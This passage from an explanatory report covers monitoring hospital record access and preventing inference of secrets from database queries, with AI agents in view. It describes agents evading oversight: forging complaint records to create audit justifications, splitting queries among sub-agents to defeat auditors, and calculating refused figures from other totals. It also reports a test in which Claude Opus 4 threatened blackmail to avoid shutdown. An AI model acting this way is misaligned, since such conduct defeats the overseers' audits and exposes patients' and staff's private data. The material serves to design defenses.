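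A second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, treats about 500,000 patients a year. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021) reports that OLVG automatically logged who opened which files but didn't review the log often enough. Its own policy called for checking a sample of the log every four weeks, but in fifteen and a half months it took two samples and checked eight individual records, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2020). The report on one of the samples was a single page of figures and a graph, with no analysis. The authority fined OLVG €440,000, again partly for weak logins.

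OLVG has since begun scoring every access by how likely it is to be improper. At least every two weeks, staff pick a random day and review its 50 highest-scoring accesses. The hospital can sustain this workload, and the authority considered the violation over. But if staff review one day in fourteen, an employee who snoops once has a 13 in 14 chance that nobody reviews that day.

### Finding a reason in the database

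A large hospital has too many accesses to check each one by hand. In one week, the University of Michigan Health System logged about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) used that log to test whether software could find the reason for each access without asking anyone.

They reasoned that a hospital's database usually already contains the reason someone opened a patient's record. If Dr. Dave opened Alice's record, the appointments table may show that she had an appointment with him. The software looks for a path through the database from the patient to the user who opened the record. Here the path goes from Alice to the appointment to Dave. A longer path might go from Bob to his appointment with Dr. Mike, then to the pediatrics department, where Mike works, and then to Dave, who also works there.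 An appointment between Alice and someone else does not by itself explain why Dave opened her record, because that path doesn't reach Dave.

Each type of path is a template, which the software runs as a query over the whole log. Fabbri and LeFevre wrote some templates by hand and had software propose any type of path that explained at least 1% of the accesses it was trained on. An administrator would then approve the proposals that made sense.

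Four simple templates explained 90% of the week's accesses. An access was explained if the patient had an appointment or visit with the user, if the patient had a document written by the user, or if the user had opened the same record before. This last template accounted for most of the explained accesses. The other three explained only about 11% of first-time accesses, largely because the appointments table lists the doctor but not the nurses who work with her.

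To fill that gap, the researchers used software to infer which people work together, based on whether they opened the same patients' records during the first six days. One group was clearly the cancer center. Another combined psychiatric staff with medical students, who were presumably on rotation there. With these groups added, the templates explained over 94% of accesses on the seventh day.

If that rate held all week, up to 6% of 4.5 million accesses, or 270,000, would remain unexplained. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 22,500 hours, a week's work for more than 560 people. Most of these accesses would probably be innocent. One of the departments with the most unexplained accesses was a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital, and the data did not include the reason each nurse saw a patient.

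An explained access can still be improper. Fabbri and LeFevre tested how often the templates would explain an access that had no reason behind it. For every real access, they generated a fake one that paired a random user with a random patient. With suitable groups, more than 90% of the accesses that the templates explained were real. When the researchers added data on laboratory tests, medication and radiology, that share fell to 66% at the same group size, so the templates explained about one fake access for every two real ones.

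This test is too easy because real snoops don't choose patients at random. A nurse at the cancer center who is curious about a neighbor being treated there belongs to the right group, so the software would count her access as explained. The repeat template has a worse flaw, because it would count all her later accesses as explained even if she had no reason for the first. A hospital should accept a repeat access only if the first one had some other explanation.

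The method should work better for the billing agent than for nurses. Every proper access by the agent belongs to a complaint, so a path should lead from the patient through the complaint to the agent. If the hospital sets up its task templates well, nearly all of the agent's accesses will have such a path, and a missing path will be much stronger evidence of a problem than for a nurse who helps out on every ward.

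### An agent that can write its own explanation

The method relies on users not creating records just to justify what they read. A doctor rarely has a reason to invent an appointment, and doing so would be a nuisance, but an agent can add such a record in a fraction of a second.

Suppose the hospital lets the billing agent register new complaints to save clerks the typing. The agent registers a complaint in the name of a patient who never complained, assigns it to itself and opens her billing file. The auditing software then finds a complete path from the patient to the agent, in a log that is intact and accurately records what the agent did. A misaligned agent might do this to hide its reason for opening the file. An overzealous agent might also do it if it can't open a file without a complaint number and treats the missing number as a clerical error.

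Documents have the same weakness, because an agent that may add notes to a patient's file can link itself to the patient by writing one. The inferred groups are also unsafe. The software derives them from access patterns, so an agent that reads enough cancer patients' records will start to look like a member of the cancer center.

The hospital can fix this by accepting a row as an explanation only if someone other than the agent created it before the access. For an emailed complaint, this could be the mail server's record of the incoming message. The hospital therefore has to log who wrote each row as well as who read it. Rows shouldn't count if the agent's sub-agents wrote them or if a clerk approved them in bulk at the agent's request. These restrictions will leave more proper accesses unexplained, so the hospital needs to keep the tables that justify access separate from those the agent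 works in.

### When misuse is rare

Anomaly detection flags accesses that differ from the usual pattern, without checking whether there was a reason for them. For example, it would flag a clerk who normally opens 20 files a day and suddenly opens 400. Some detectors use fixed rules, and others learn what is normal from past logs.

In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (2026), Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues trained a neural network to compress log entries and then rebuild them. The network learns to rebuild ordinary entries well, so a large error suggests an unusual one. It reached a high F1 score of 0.93, but the researchers invented the whole log. They started with 2,000 entries by 50 fictitious users, then enlarged the log to 10,500 entries by varying the originals and adding more anomalies. They created the anomalies by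 giving users unrelated departments or unusually large numbers of records. The score therefore shows that the network can find these two kinds of anomaly, but not whether it would catch a nurse who looks up one neighbor on her own ward during her own shift.

*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) also used a simulated log, with 500 sessions that included 99 planted anomalies. According to the abstract, simple rules, such as flagging anyone who opens a record more than 14 days after the patient's discharge, caught all 99, and about 85% of their alarms were genuine (a precision of 0.85). This contradicts the results section, where the same rules detected none of the anomalies in the same data. The abstract's figures are still useful as a best case, because even a detector that good would struggle in a real hospital.

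A precision of 0.85 means about 116 alarms, 99 of them genuine and 17 false. Since 401 sessions were normal, the rules raised a false alarm on about 4.2% of them. That was tolerable only because a fifth of all sessions were anomalies. In general,

precision = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of sessions that are misuse, d is the share of misuse that the detector catches, and f is the share of normal sessions that set off a false alarm. The table keeps d at 100% and f at 4.2%, and shows what happens in a million sessions as misuse becomes rarer.

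| Share of sessions that are misuse | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8%, as in the simulation | 198,000 | 34,000 | 85% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 42,000 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 42,400 | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 42,400 | 0.2% |

Nobody knows the real share of misuse in a typical hospital, but it is surely far below a fifth. If one session in 10,000 were misuse, a reviewer would have to go through more than 400 alarms to find one genuine case, and would probably stop reading carefully long before that. For even half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to raise false alarms on only about one normal session in 10,000, roughly 1/400 of the rate in the simulation.

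A less sensitive detector raises fewer alarms but also catches fewer anomalies. On a larger log of invented records, Hoang compared the rules with Isolation Forest, a standard method that flags records that are easy to separate from the rest. Isolation Forest raised 79% fewer alarms but missed about 91% of the anomalies, while the rules missed roughly half.

The billing agent does one narrow kind of work, so its normal behavior should vary less than a doctor's, and the hospital could set tighter limits with fewer false alarms. But if the supplier replaces the model or the hospital rewrites the agent's instructions, the old pattern no longer describes normal behavior. A detector trained on the agent's past behavior also can't flag misuse that has gone on since the first day.

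### Warning people who snoop

If reviewers can catch only some misuse, the hospital also wants to deter the rest of the staff. The best direct evidence that deterrence can work comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), which tested a simple warning email at a large academic medical center.

Between January and July 2018, the center's monitoring system identified 444 employees who had opened records without permission. Of these, 219 picked at random received an email the same night saying that the center knew of no work reason for them to have opened the patient's record, and that looking without authorization violates the patient's privacy. The other 225 received nothing. By the end of July, four of the warned employees (2%) had opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the unwarned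 (40%).

That is a very large difference, and chance can't plausibly explain it. The paper labels the trial "nonrandomized" without explaining why, although it describes the selection as random. One of its three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring to hospitals. The description of the statistics also includes a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different study. An independent replication would be worth having, though none of this makes the result wrong.

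The trial mainly shows that an email warning stops people from going back to a record they have already opened. The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, and 313 of them involved the same patient as the first. All four repeat violations in the warned group did too. Only 13 of the unwarned group's further violations involved a new patient, too few to say much about whether a warning makes someone stop snooping altogether.

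The center didn't discipline anyone until the trial was over, so the warned employees changed their behavior without having been punished. They may have been ashamed, or afraid of what would come next. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019), a survey of 303 staff at a Taiwanese medical center, supports fear as part of the explanation. Employees who thought punishment more certain or more severe also expressed a stronger intention to follow the privacy rules. Unlike the trial, though, the survey measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

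An agent sent the same email might well comply, but only as it would with any other instruction, and only while the email is in its context. Later sessions would start without the warning unless the hospital added it to the agent's permanent instructions. The trial provides no evidence about how an agent with its own aims would react.

### How often a hospital has to audit

Game theory can be used to work out how much auditing is needed to deter misuse. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models the auditing of Vanderbilt University Medical Center's access log as a game between an auditor and an employee who wants to look at a record. The auditor can check only some alerts and commits in advance to a probability of checking each kind. The employee knows these probabilities and picks the most attractive option, which may be to do nothing.

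Suppose the employee gains G if nobody audits the access and loses L if somebody does. With an audit probability of p, the expected result is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Snooping stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ G / (G + L)

Take a gain of 100 and the number of alerts at Vanderbilt, where seven alert types together produced about 461 a day in 2017.

| Loss if audited (L) | Audit probability needed | Audits a day out of 461 alerts |
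|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 / 500 = 20% | 92 |
| 10 | 100 / 110 = 91% | 419 |
| 0 | 100 / 100 = 100% | 461 |

A nurse who could lose her job is near the top of the table, where checking one alert in five is enough to deter her. If a snooper would lose almost nothing by being caught, the hospital has to check nearly every alert. If the snooper would lose nothing at all, even checking every alert only reduces the expected gain from snooping to zero, and that assumes the audit takes away whatever the snooper gained.

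Vanderbilt's real alerts went off when, for instance, an employee opened the record of a co-worker, of someone with the same last name, or of someone living within half a mile. They covered about 0.24% of the roughly 192,000 accesses on a working day. Yan and colleagues, who describe real attacks as extremely rare, set the gains and losses with an expert's help. For the same-last-name alert, the gain was 400 and the loss 2,000, so the hospital would have to audit one in six of these alerts. Applying the formula to all seven alert types gives a total of about 72 audits a day, slightly above the range of budgets the researchers tested (30 to 70).

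One proposal for a hospital that can't audit enough requests to deter snooping is to add warnings. Some suspicious requests bring up a message that the access may be investigated, and the user can go ahead or quit. Suppose the hospital can audit only 10% of same-last-name alerts, and a snooper gains 400 if he isn't audited and loses 2,000 if he is. Without warnings, his expected result is 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160, so he goes ahead every time. If the system instead warns on a random 60% of these requests and the hospital audits only those, one warned request in six gets an audit, which is just enough to make a warned snooper quit. This prevents 60% of the attempts with the same number of audits, although the other 40% carry no risk for him.

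With a budget of 50 audits a day, warnings improved the auditor's expected result by 31% to 47%, depending on the assumptions. These figures are based on real logs and a hypothetical attacker who is assumed to act alone and be perfectly rational. But in Vanderbilt's records, 18.6% of users who got a warning gave up on opening the record, and most of them presumably had a proper reason to open it.

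A snooper could also quit when warned and try again later. Yan and colleagues set aside a small part of the audit budget for people who do this, assuming there will be few of them. That assumption is less safe for an agent, which can make many requests quickly and through several sub-agents. The hospital would have to count all of those requests as one user's attempts.

### What an agent has to lose

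The formula requires a value for L, and it isn't clear that an agent has one. The hospital can revoke the agent's credential, have the supplier retrain the model, or just note the result.

Deterrence doesn't apply to an overzealous agent. It opened the psychiatric notes because they seemed useful for the complaint, without weighing a gain against a risk. Reviewing the logs is still valuable because the hospital can then correct the agent's instructions or narrow the template. This may work better than it does with people, since the medical center had to email 219 employees individually, while one corrected template applies to every copy of the billing agent from then on.

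A hijacked agent has nothing to lose either, and the outsider steering it has very little. By the time of the audit, the outsider may already have the patient's file, and he will lose only the use of the agent, which he might hijack again with another letter. In the formula, L is the outsider's whole result after an audit, including anything he keeps. If he keeps the file and suffers no penalty, L is positive, and no audit probability will deter him.

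A misaligned agent might count revocation or retraining as a loss if either would frustrate its aims. In Anthropic's tests in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail after learning that it would be shut down, which suggests that some models have acted as if replacement were a loss. But a hospital shouldn't rely on the prospect of such a loss to deter misuse, because in those tests it gave the model a reason to act against the company rather than behave better. The hospital also can't calculate how many audits it would need, because nobody can measure how large the loss is for a given model.

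Auditing an agent's accesses can deter people from misusing it or running it carelessly, at rates like those for other staff, because they have something to lose. A clerk who uses the agent to look up her neighbor risks her job just as if she had opened the file herself, provided the log names her. The agent's human owner runs the same risk, and the supplier may lose a contract.

For the agent itself, the hospital should treat log review as a way to find and stop misuse, and judge it by how much it finds and how fast. Vanderbilt's model schedules audits at the end of each day, by which time an agent could have opened tens of thousands of records. The first check therefore has to be automatic and run within seconds, for instance by looking for a complaint that matches each access. If the software suspended the agent's credential after five accesses without a match, the damage would stop there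 whether or not log review deterred the agent. People could then review those five accesses.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model is an obvious choice to judge the accesses that simple rules can't settle. It can read the letter, the complaint and the query together, and it reads the thousandth case as carefully as the first. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts to look for break-ins, more than any team of people could have reviewed.

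In Michigan, an AI reviewer could check the 270,000 unexplained accesses each week. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the proper ones, people would have about 2,700 false alarms to check. At five minutes each, that would take 225 hours, so full review would need six reviewers instead of more than 560, which a large hospital could afford. But when misuse is rare, most flags can still be false. If 27 of the 270,000 accesses were improper and the model caught all of them, 99% of its flags would be false alarms.

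It is harder to find out how many improper accesses the model would miss. Suppose people recheck 300 randomly chosen accesses that the model cleared and find nothing wrong. The true share of misuse among the cleared accesses could still be as high as 1%, or about 2,700 a week. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 rechecks. It would take less work to plant improper accesses to invented patients' records and count how many the model reports, much as the hospital would test its human approvers. The result applies only to the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to plant, so the privacy office should add new kinds whenever it finds a real case.

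If a reviewing model and the billing agent are versions of the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and the reviewer may accept the same bad reasons for access that the agent did. Using a reviewer from a different developer reduces this risk, though models trained on similar text may still share weaknesses. Like a human reviewer, the model should judge each access by records that don't come from the agent and give little weight to the agent's own account.

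An AI reviewer can also give different verdicts on the same case, as the repeated tests of MetaPermit showed. For log review, the hospital can run each case several times and send any with split verdicts to a person. The extra time matters little because nobody is waiting for the answer.

The reviewing agent also reads confidential data, and more of it than the billing agent does, so it needs its own identity and log. It should be able to read the entries and report on them, but not change them, send anything outside the privacy office, or take instructions from the text it reviews. A person also has to be accountable for its verdicts, because if nobody follows up on its flags, the hospital will be in the same position as Haga and OLVG, which had complete logs that no one acted on.

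## Can a system refuse queries that together reveal a secret?

Reviewers judge accesses one at a time, but a series of individually proper accesses can reveal a secret. Suppose a hospital lets its agents ask for payroll totals but never for one person's salary. An agent asks for the total pay of the 31 people in radiology, which is $2,460,000. It then asks for the total without the department head, which is $2,150,000. Both queries appear in the log as routine reads from the lowest tier, but together they tell the agent that the head of radiology earns $310,000.

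Methods that prevent queries from together revealing a secret are called inference control. One approach, which database researchers were already studying in the 1970s, is to refuse the query that would let someone calculate the secret, but that query is hard to recognize.

### Why a minimum group size fails

The simplest rule is to refuse any total that covers fewer than k people. The database also has to refuse totals that cover almost everybody, because the asker could subtract one of those from the grand total. The two radiology queries pass both checks.

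*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how little this rule achieves. In its example, the database of an invented college with twelve employees gives totals only for groups of two to ten people. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the database refuses a query for the total salary of women who fit that description. But it does give the total for all five women, $90,000, and for the other four, $75,000, which reveals that Dodd earns $15,000. The query for the other four women is a tracker, meaning a permitted query that helps the asker calculate the answer to a forbidden one.

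This tracker works only for Dodd. A general tracker works for everyone in the database. Any group can serve as one if it has at least 2k and at most n − 2k members, where n is the number of people in the database. In the college that means four to eight people, so the seven men will do. The asker needs these totals:

| Group | Total pay |
|---|---|
| Men, plus any female professor of computer science | $119,000 |
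| Women, plus any female professor of computer science | $90,000 |
| Men and women, from two separate queries | $194,000 |

The first two totals together count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so her salary is 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = $15,000. To get another person's salary, the asker keeps the split into men and women and changes the description.

Raising the minimum group size, k, doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist as long as k is no more than a quarter of the database, and a more elaborate version with two nested groups works up to a third. In a hospital with 5,000 employees and a minimum of 1,000, any group of 2,000 to 3,000 people would still be a tracker, and the hospital could no longer look up the payroll of a single department.

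Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite work by Jan Schlörer, who calculated that under simple assumptions more than 99% of possible groups are often trackers, so an asker can find one by guessing. Schlörer also found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knows ten such facts about a patient can find a tracker for that patient, if one exists, within 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 queries. This would be tedious for a person at a terminal, but an agent that sends 2,000 queries an hour could do it in about half an hour.

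An agent can also reveal a secret without malicious intent. If a clerk asks for the average pay of female radiologists and the database refuses because there is only one, an overzealous agent may treat the refusal as a technical obstacle and calculate the figure from two larger totals.

### Limiting the overlap between queries

The radiology trick works because the two groups share 30 members. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, asked what happens if the database forbids such overlap. In their model, every query adds up the values of exactly k people, no two queries may share more than r people, and the asker already knows l of the values. To work out one more value, the asker then needs at least

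1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

queries. The reason is that the first query brings in k people, and the asker has to cancel out all of them except the target and those whose values are already known. Cancelling someone takes another query that includes that person, and each new query can include only r people from the first.

Suppose each query covers 100 people, any two queries share at most one person, and the asker has no prior knowledge. The asker then needs at least 100 queries to learn the secret. Dobkin and colleagues give a method that takes 199, provided the database has at least 9,901 people. If it has fewer than 5,050, no series of permitted queries can reveal the secret, a guarantee that a minimum group size does not offer. For a larger database, the hospital could also cap the number of queries.

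An overlap limit also makes the database much less useful. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, a textbook extract, notes that the database can't release figures for both a group and part of it, such as all patients and those who had a certain treatment. Without a cap on queries, the limit gives even large databases little protection, because an agent sending 2,000 queries an hour can send 199 in six minutes.

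A set of totals can also reveal individual values when the totals overlap only slightly. In another example from Dobkin and colleagues, nine donors give money to political parties, and the database releases totals by industry, party, region and the favor the administration shows the donor. Each of the twelve totals covers three donors. Together they look like an ordinary statistical table, but they are enough to work out all nine donations.

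### Checking each query against the earlier ones

Query auditing replaces these rules of thumb with a direct test. A program called the query auditor records every answered query and refuses a new one if its answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. For queries that ask for totals, the test uses linear algebra.

For example, suppose three employees, Ann, Ben and Cara, earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and an agent asks for the total salary of each pair. The auditor writes each query as a row, with a 1 for each person included in the total and a 0 for everyone else.

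| Query | Ann | Ben | Cara | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | $90,000 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | $110,000 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | $100,000 |

The first two rows are harmless together. Subtracting one from the other shows that Cara earns $20,000 more than Ann but doesn't reveal either salary. With the third row, first − second + third gives 2, 0, 0, which is twice Ann's salary. Doing the same with the answers gives 90,000 − 110,000 + 100,000 = 80,000, so Ann earns $40,000 and the other two salaries follow. The auditor therefore refuses the third query, although a rule that any two queries may share at most one person would have allowed it.

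In general, the auditor refuses a query if adding and subtracting multiples of the rows can produce a row with a single nonzero entry. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) describes how Audit Expert, a method Chin and Özsoyoglu proposed in the early 1980s, makes this check efficiently. It keeps the rows in a reduced form in which any revealed value has its own row, and updating that form takes on the order of n² steps per query. For 5,000 employees, that is about 25 million steps, which take a modern computer a fraction of a second. For 500,000 patients, it could reach 250 billion, which is a lot to do before every answer. According to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, Audit Expert was considered suitable only for small databases when it had to check queries as they arrived, but it can handle large ones in a static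 mode.

The history also limits how much the auditor can ever answer. After the first two queries about Ann, Ben and Cara, it must refuse every total that the asker can't already calculate, because a third independent total would reveal all three values. With n people, it can answer at most n − 1 independent totals.

### How a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose an agent learns that three values add up to 15 and then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would not show which value was the largest, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The largest must therefore be exactly 5, so the agent can infer from the refusal that all three values are 5, which is the information the refusal was meant to protect.

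Deng gives an example that uses only maximum queries. A user knows that the largest of four values is 10, and the auditor refuses to give the largest of the first three. Only an answer below 10 would have revealed anything, so the user can infer from the refusal that the fourth value is 10.

A refusal can also reveal values when combined with a later answer. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example in which all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would pin somebody's value down to within one unit. When the auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two values, the asker learns that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The asker then requests the sum of the second and third values and gets 50. The second value can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

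In all three cases the auditor looked at the real data to decide whether to refuse, so its decision carried information about the data.

### Auditors whose refusals reveal nothing

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes an auditor that decides whether to refuse a query using only what the asker already knows: the past queries, their answers and the new query. The asker could simulate the auditor by running the same program and predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new.

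To apply this to maximum queries, the auditor must first know when past answers fix somebody's value. *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2000) gives a test for this. A value is fixed when only one person in a group could have reached that group's maximum. Suppose the highest bill is $9,000 between two patients, Dora and Emil, and $4,000 between Dora and Fay. Dora's bill is no more than $4,000, so the $9,000 bill must be Emil's. The $4,000 bill could be Dora's or Fay's, so neither of their values is fixed.

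Now suppose the agent has only the first answer, $9,000, and asks for the highest bill among Dora and Fay. A simulatable auditor doesn't look the answer up. It goes through the possibilities:

- If the answer is below $9,000, Emil's bill must be $9,000.
- If it is exactly $9,000, no bill is fixed.
- If it is above $9,000, that bill must be Fay's.

Because some possible answers would reveal a patient's bill, the auditor refuses the query regardless of the actual bills. The check is quick because it depends only on whether the new answer is below, equal to or above each past answer, so t different past answers give at most 2t + 1 cases to try. The auditor can allow more queries when the groups are larger. For example, if the first query had covered Dora, Emil and two other patients, and the second had covered Dora, Emil and two new ones, the auditor would allow the second query because every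 possible answer would leave at least two patients who could have each maximum bill.

For totals, the test on rows of ones and zeros is already simulatable, because it uses only the questions, not the salaries. But it protects only exact values. If Ann and Ben can each earn at most $100,000 and their total is $199,000, each must earn between $99,000 and $100,000, yet the test would still allow that total to be released. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a later paper on leaks through related data, calls protecting only against exact reconstruction a weak security model.

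A strict simulatable auditor can't simply add a rule against answers that nearly reveal a value. In Shmatikov's example, the sum of two values could always turn out to be 1 or less, which would nearly reveal both, so the auditor would have to refuse every query for the sum of two values. But if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the chance that a sum falls that close to either end of its range is only one in 10,000.

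The probabilistic version by Kenthapadi and colleagues takes such chances into account. It assumes a known probability distribution for the salaries and divides their range into bands. An answer is a breach if it changes the probability that someone's salary is in a given band by more than a set factor. To judge a new query, the auditor randomly draws many possible payrolls that fit all the past answers, calculates the new query's answer for each, and refuses if too many of these would be breaches. An asker who knows the distribution could do the same, so the refusal still reveals nothing.

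The guarantee is now that a breach is unlikely, and it depends on how accurate the assumed distribution is. The risk also accumulates with each query. To keep the chance of any breach below 1% over 10,000 queries, the auditor can accept a risk of about one in a million per query. An agent making 2,000 queries an hour reaches 10,000 in five hours.

All simulatable auditors refuse some queries needlessly. After giving the total of three bills, a strict auditor must always refuse to give the largest, because the answer would reveal every bill if all three were equal. Three hospital bills are hardly ever equal, so nearly all of these refusals protect nothing, yet they keep a clerk from learning the largest bill in a small group.

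Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, instead propose an auditor that computes everything each refusal reveals and adds it to what the asker is assumed to know when the next query arrives. In Shmatikov's example, the auditor would record after the first refusal that two values are either both very low or both very high. It could then refuse the next query too, because an answer of 50 would reveal which. The approach covers sums, maximums, minimums and deviations, but every query requires solving a series of optimization problems. Recording leaks also can't help where a single refusal reveals everything, as with the three values that add up to 15. There the auditor has to refuse in some harmless cases too, so that the asker can't tell them apart from the harmful one.

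### Yes-or-no data

Much of what a hospital wants to hide is a yes or a no, such as whether a patient has restricted psychiatric notes. Linear algebra misses leaks in such data. Suppose an agent gets three counts, adapted here from Shmatikov's slides:

- One of Ann, Ben and Will has psychiatric notes.
- One of Ben and Zoe has them.
- One of Ann and Zoe has them.

If these counts were sums of money, they wouldn't reveal anyone's amount. But the second and third counts mean that Ann and Ben either both have notes or both don't. They can't both have notes, because the first count is only one. So neither does, and Will and Zoe do.

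Kleinberg and colleagues proved that catching all such cases is a coNP-complete problem, which means there is probably no efficient way to do it, as Jonsson and Krokhin explain in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (2008). An algorithm that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Jonsson and Krokhin extended the result to other queries on data with a limited number of possible values. Auditing only maximums or only minimums is easy, but auditing a mixture of the two is hard, and so is auditing medians.

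This result concerns the worst case. A hospital's auditor might well settle most real queries in a moment, and it can refuse any that it hasn't settled after ten seconds. Some restricted kinds of query are also easy to audit. Kleinberg and colleagues give a fast method for counts over a single range, such as patients aged 40 to 49, but the problem becomes hard again with ranges in two dimensions, such as age and date of admission.

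They also propose a cautious rule that is quick to check. Suppose Will has psychiatric notes, Ben doesn't, and every count so far has included both of them or neither. The answers would be the same if Ben had the notes instead of Will, so no one can tell from them which of the two does. If every patient has such a partner, the answers don't reveal whether any particular patient has notes. The rule refuses many harmless queries, and the auditor has to look at the real data to apply it, so its refusals may leak information.

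A strict simulatable auditor would not help, because it would refuse every count. A count over 40 patients could be 0 or 40, and either answer would reveal every patient's value. For yes-or-no data, the hospital therefore has to accept some probability of a breach or give up exact answers.

### Agents that pool their answers

Query auditing has the advantage of not depending on an agent's honesty or fear of punishment. But its guarantees hold only for a single asker whose knowledge the auditor can track, and agents fit that assumption poorly.

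The simplest attack is to split the queries between sub-agents. One sub-agent asks for the total pay in radiology and another asks for the total without the head of the department. If the auditor keeps a separate history for each sub-agent, each history contains only one harmless query. Researchers knew about this problem long before agents existed, and InformIT lists cooperation between users as a weakness of overlap limits. But people who collude have to find and trust each other, whereas an agent can start a dozen sub-agents and collect their answers as part of its normal work.

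The fix is to keep one shared query history for all agents and staff. The history must include staff because a clerk can paste a figure from her own screen into an agent's instructions. A shared history works for exact totals because the auditor treats everyone as one asker, so it has already checked what their pooled answers would reveal.

The drawback is that everyone also shares one limit on answers. With 5,000 employees on the payroll, the auditor can answer at most 4,999 independent totals. Agents that together request 2,000 new independent totals an hour would reach that limit in two and a half hours, after which the finance director can get only figures that can be calculated from earlier answers. An outsider who has hijacked an agent could exhaust the limit deliberately. The hospital can protect the totals it knows it will need by entering them in the history first, and it can give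 each agent a quota.

With a shared history, an agent whose first query about radiology is refused can also conclude that someone else has been asking about that department. The refusal doesn't reveal any salary, because it depends only on what the askers know between them. But it may reveal which departments the agent's colleagues are interested in, which the hospital might prefer to keep private, for example during an investigation.

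### What the auditor can't know

A shared history covers only what the database has answered, not what the person asking already knows. If Ann asks for the total of her own salary and Ben's, she can subtract hers and learn Ben's. To prevent this, the auditor could enter Ann's salary as a known value, a row with a single 1, before she asks anything. The hospital should do the same for agents. A billing agent that has opened 300 named files knows the amounts in them and can subtract them from any total that includes those patients. The auditor therefore needs the access log as well as its own history.

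The log still won't include everything the agent knows. The agent may have read a salary in an email or found it on a public website, and it may infer others from documents. An auditor that assumes askers know more is safer but refuses more queries. At the extreme, if it assumes the asker knows every salary in a total but one, it has to refuse to give any exact total, because the asker could subtract the known salaries to find the last one.

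Changes to the data cause similar trouble. Denning and colleagues assumed that nobody adds or deletes records during an attack, which a hospital can't guarantee. If one nurse joins a ward, comparing the ward's payroll before and after reveals her salary. An auditor can catch this if it records who was in the group each time, because the two rows then differ by one person. Pay raises are harder to handle. Suppose Ann and Ben earn $90,000 together, Ann gets a raise, and the new total is $94,000. An auditor that treats Ann's new salary as a separate unknown can infer only that it is $4,000 more than the old one. But if the agent has read in a memo that Ann's raise was 10%, it can work out that she used to earn $40,000.

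The last weak point is that agents usually write queries in SQL, the standard database language, which allows far more than sums. An agent could ask how many night shifts were worked by staff who earn over $100,000. Salaries determine who is in that group, so the auditor can't write down the row of ones and zeros without looking at the secret data, and its refusals may leak information again. Switching to another statistic doesn't protect the data. Dobkin and colleagues showed that an asker who gets only medians of 99 values can determine somebody's value in at most 152 queries.

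*Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) studies the more modest task of deciding whether a batch of SQL queries is suspicious after the database has answered them. It defines several degrees of suspicion, some easier to check than others. This could help the privacy office review logs, but it would not stop the agent from getting the answers.

One shared query history therefore solves the problem of collusion, but not those of outside knowledge, related changes in the data or free-form SQL. Organizations shouldn't rely on query auditing alone when they give exact answers about small groups to agents that can write their own queries.

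The hospital can avoid live auditing for much of an agent's work by preparing a fixed table of totals. The billing agent mostly needs figures such as complaints per department per month. InformIT describes a strict form of this called partitioning, in which the database sorts records into separate groups, answers only for whole groups, and adds or removes records in pairs so that a before-and-after comparison never isolates one person. Every agent sees the same figures, so agents learn nothing more by pooling them or asking faster. The hospital can audit the table once, before releasing it, and take as long as it needs. Comparing two editions of the table could still reveal Ann's raise, and someone who knows the values for all but one member of a group can still subtract them from the total to find the last one.

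Denning and colleagues concluded in 1979 that a database can't keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group the asker chooses. If the system offers only a fixed table of statistics, agents can't choose their own groups. Alternatively, agents can ask about any group, and the system adds noise to the answers.

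## What do added noise and a privacy budget protect?

Suppose the hospital lets its agents count any group of patients but adds a small random error to each answer. Subtracting one total from another then gives only a rough result. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker who asks enough questions can still work out nearly everybody's secret, even if every answer is slightly wrong.

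### How much noise is too little

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for a database of n people. The attacker knows who is in the database and wants to learn one yes-or-no fact about each person, such as whether a patient has restricted psychiatric notes. Each query counts the people in some group for whom the fact is true, and each answer is off by at most E.

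| Groups the attacker asks about | Number of queries | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|---|
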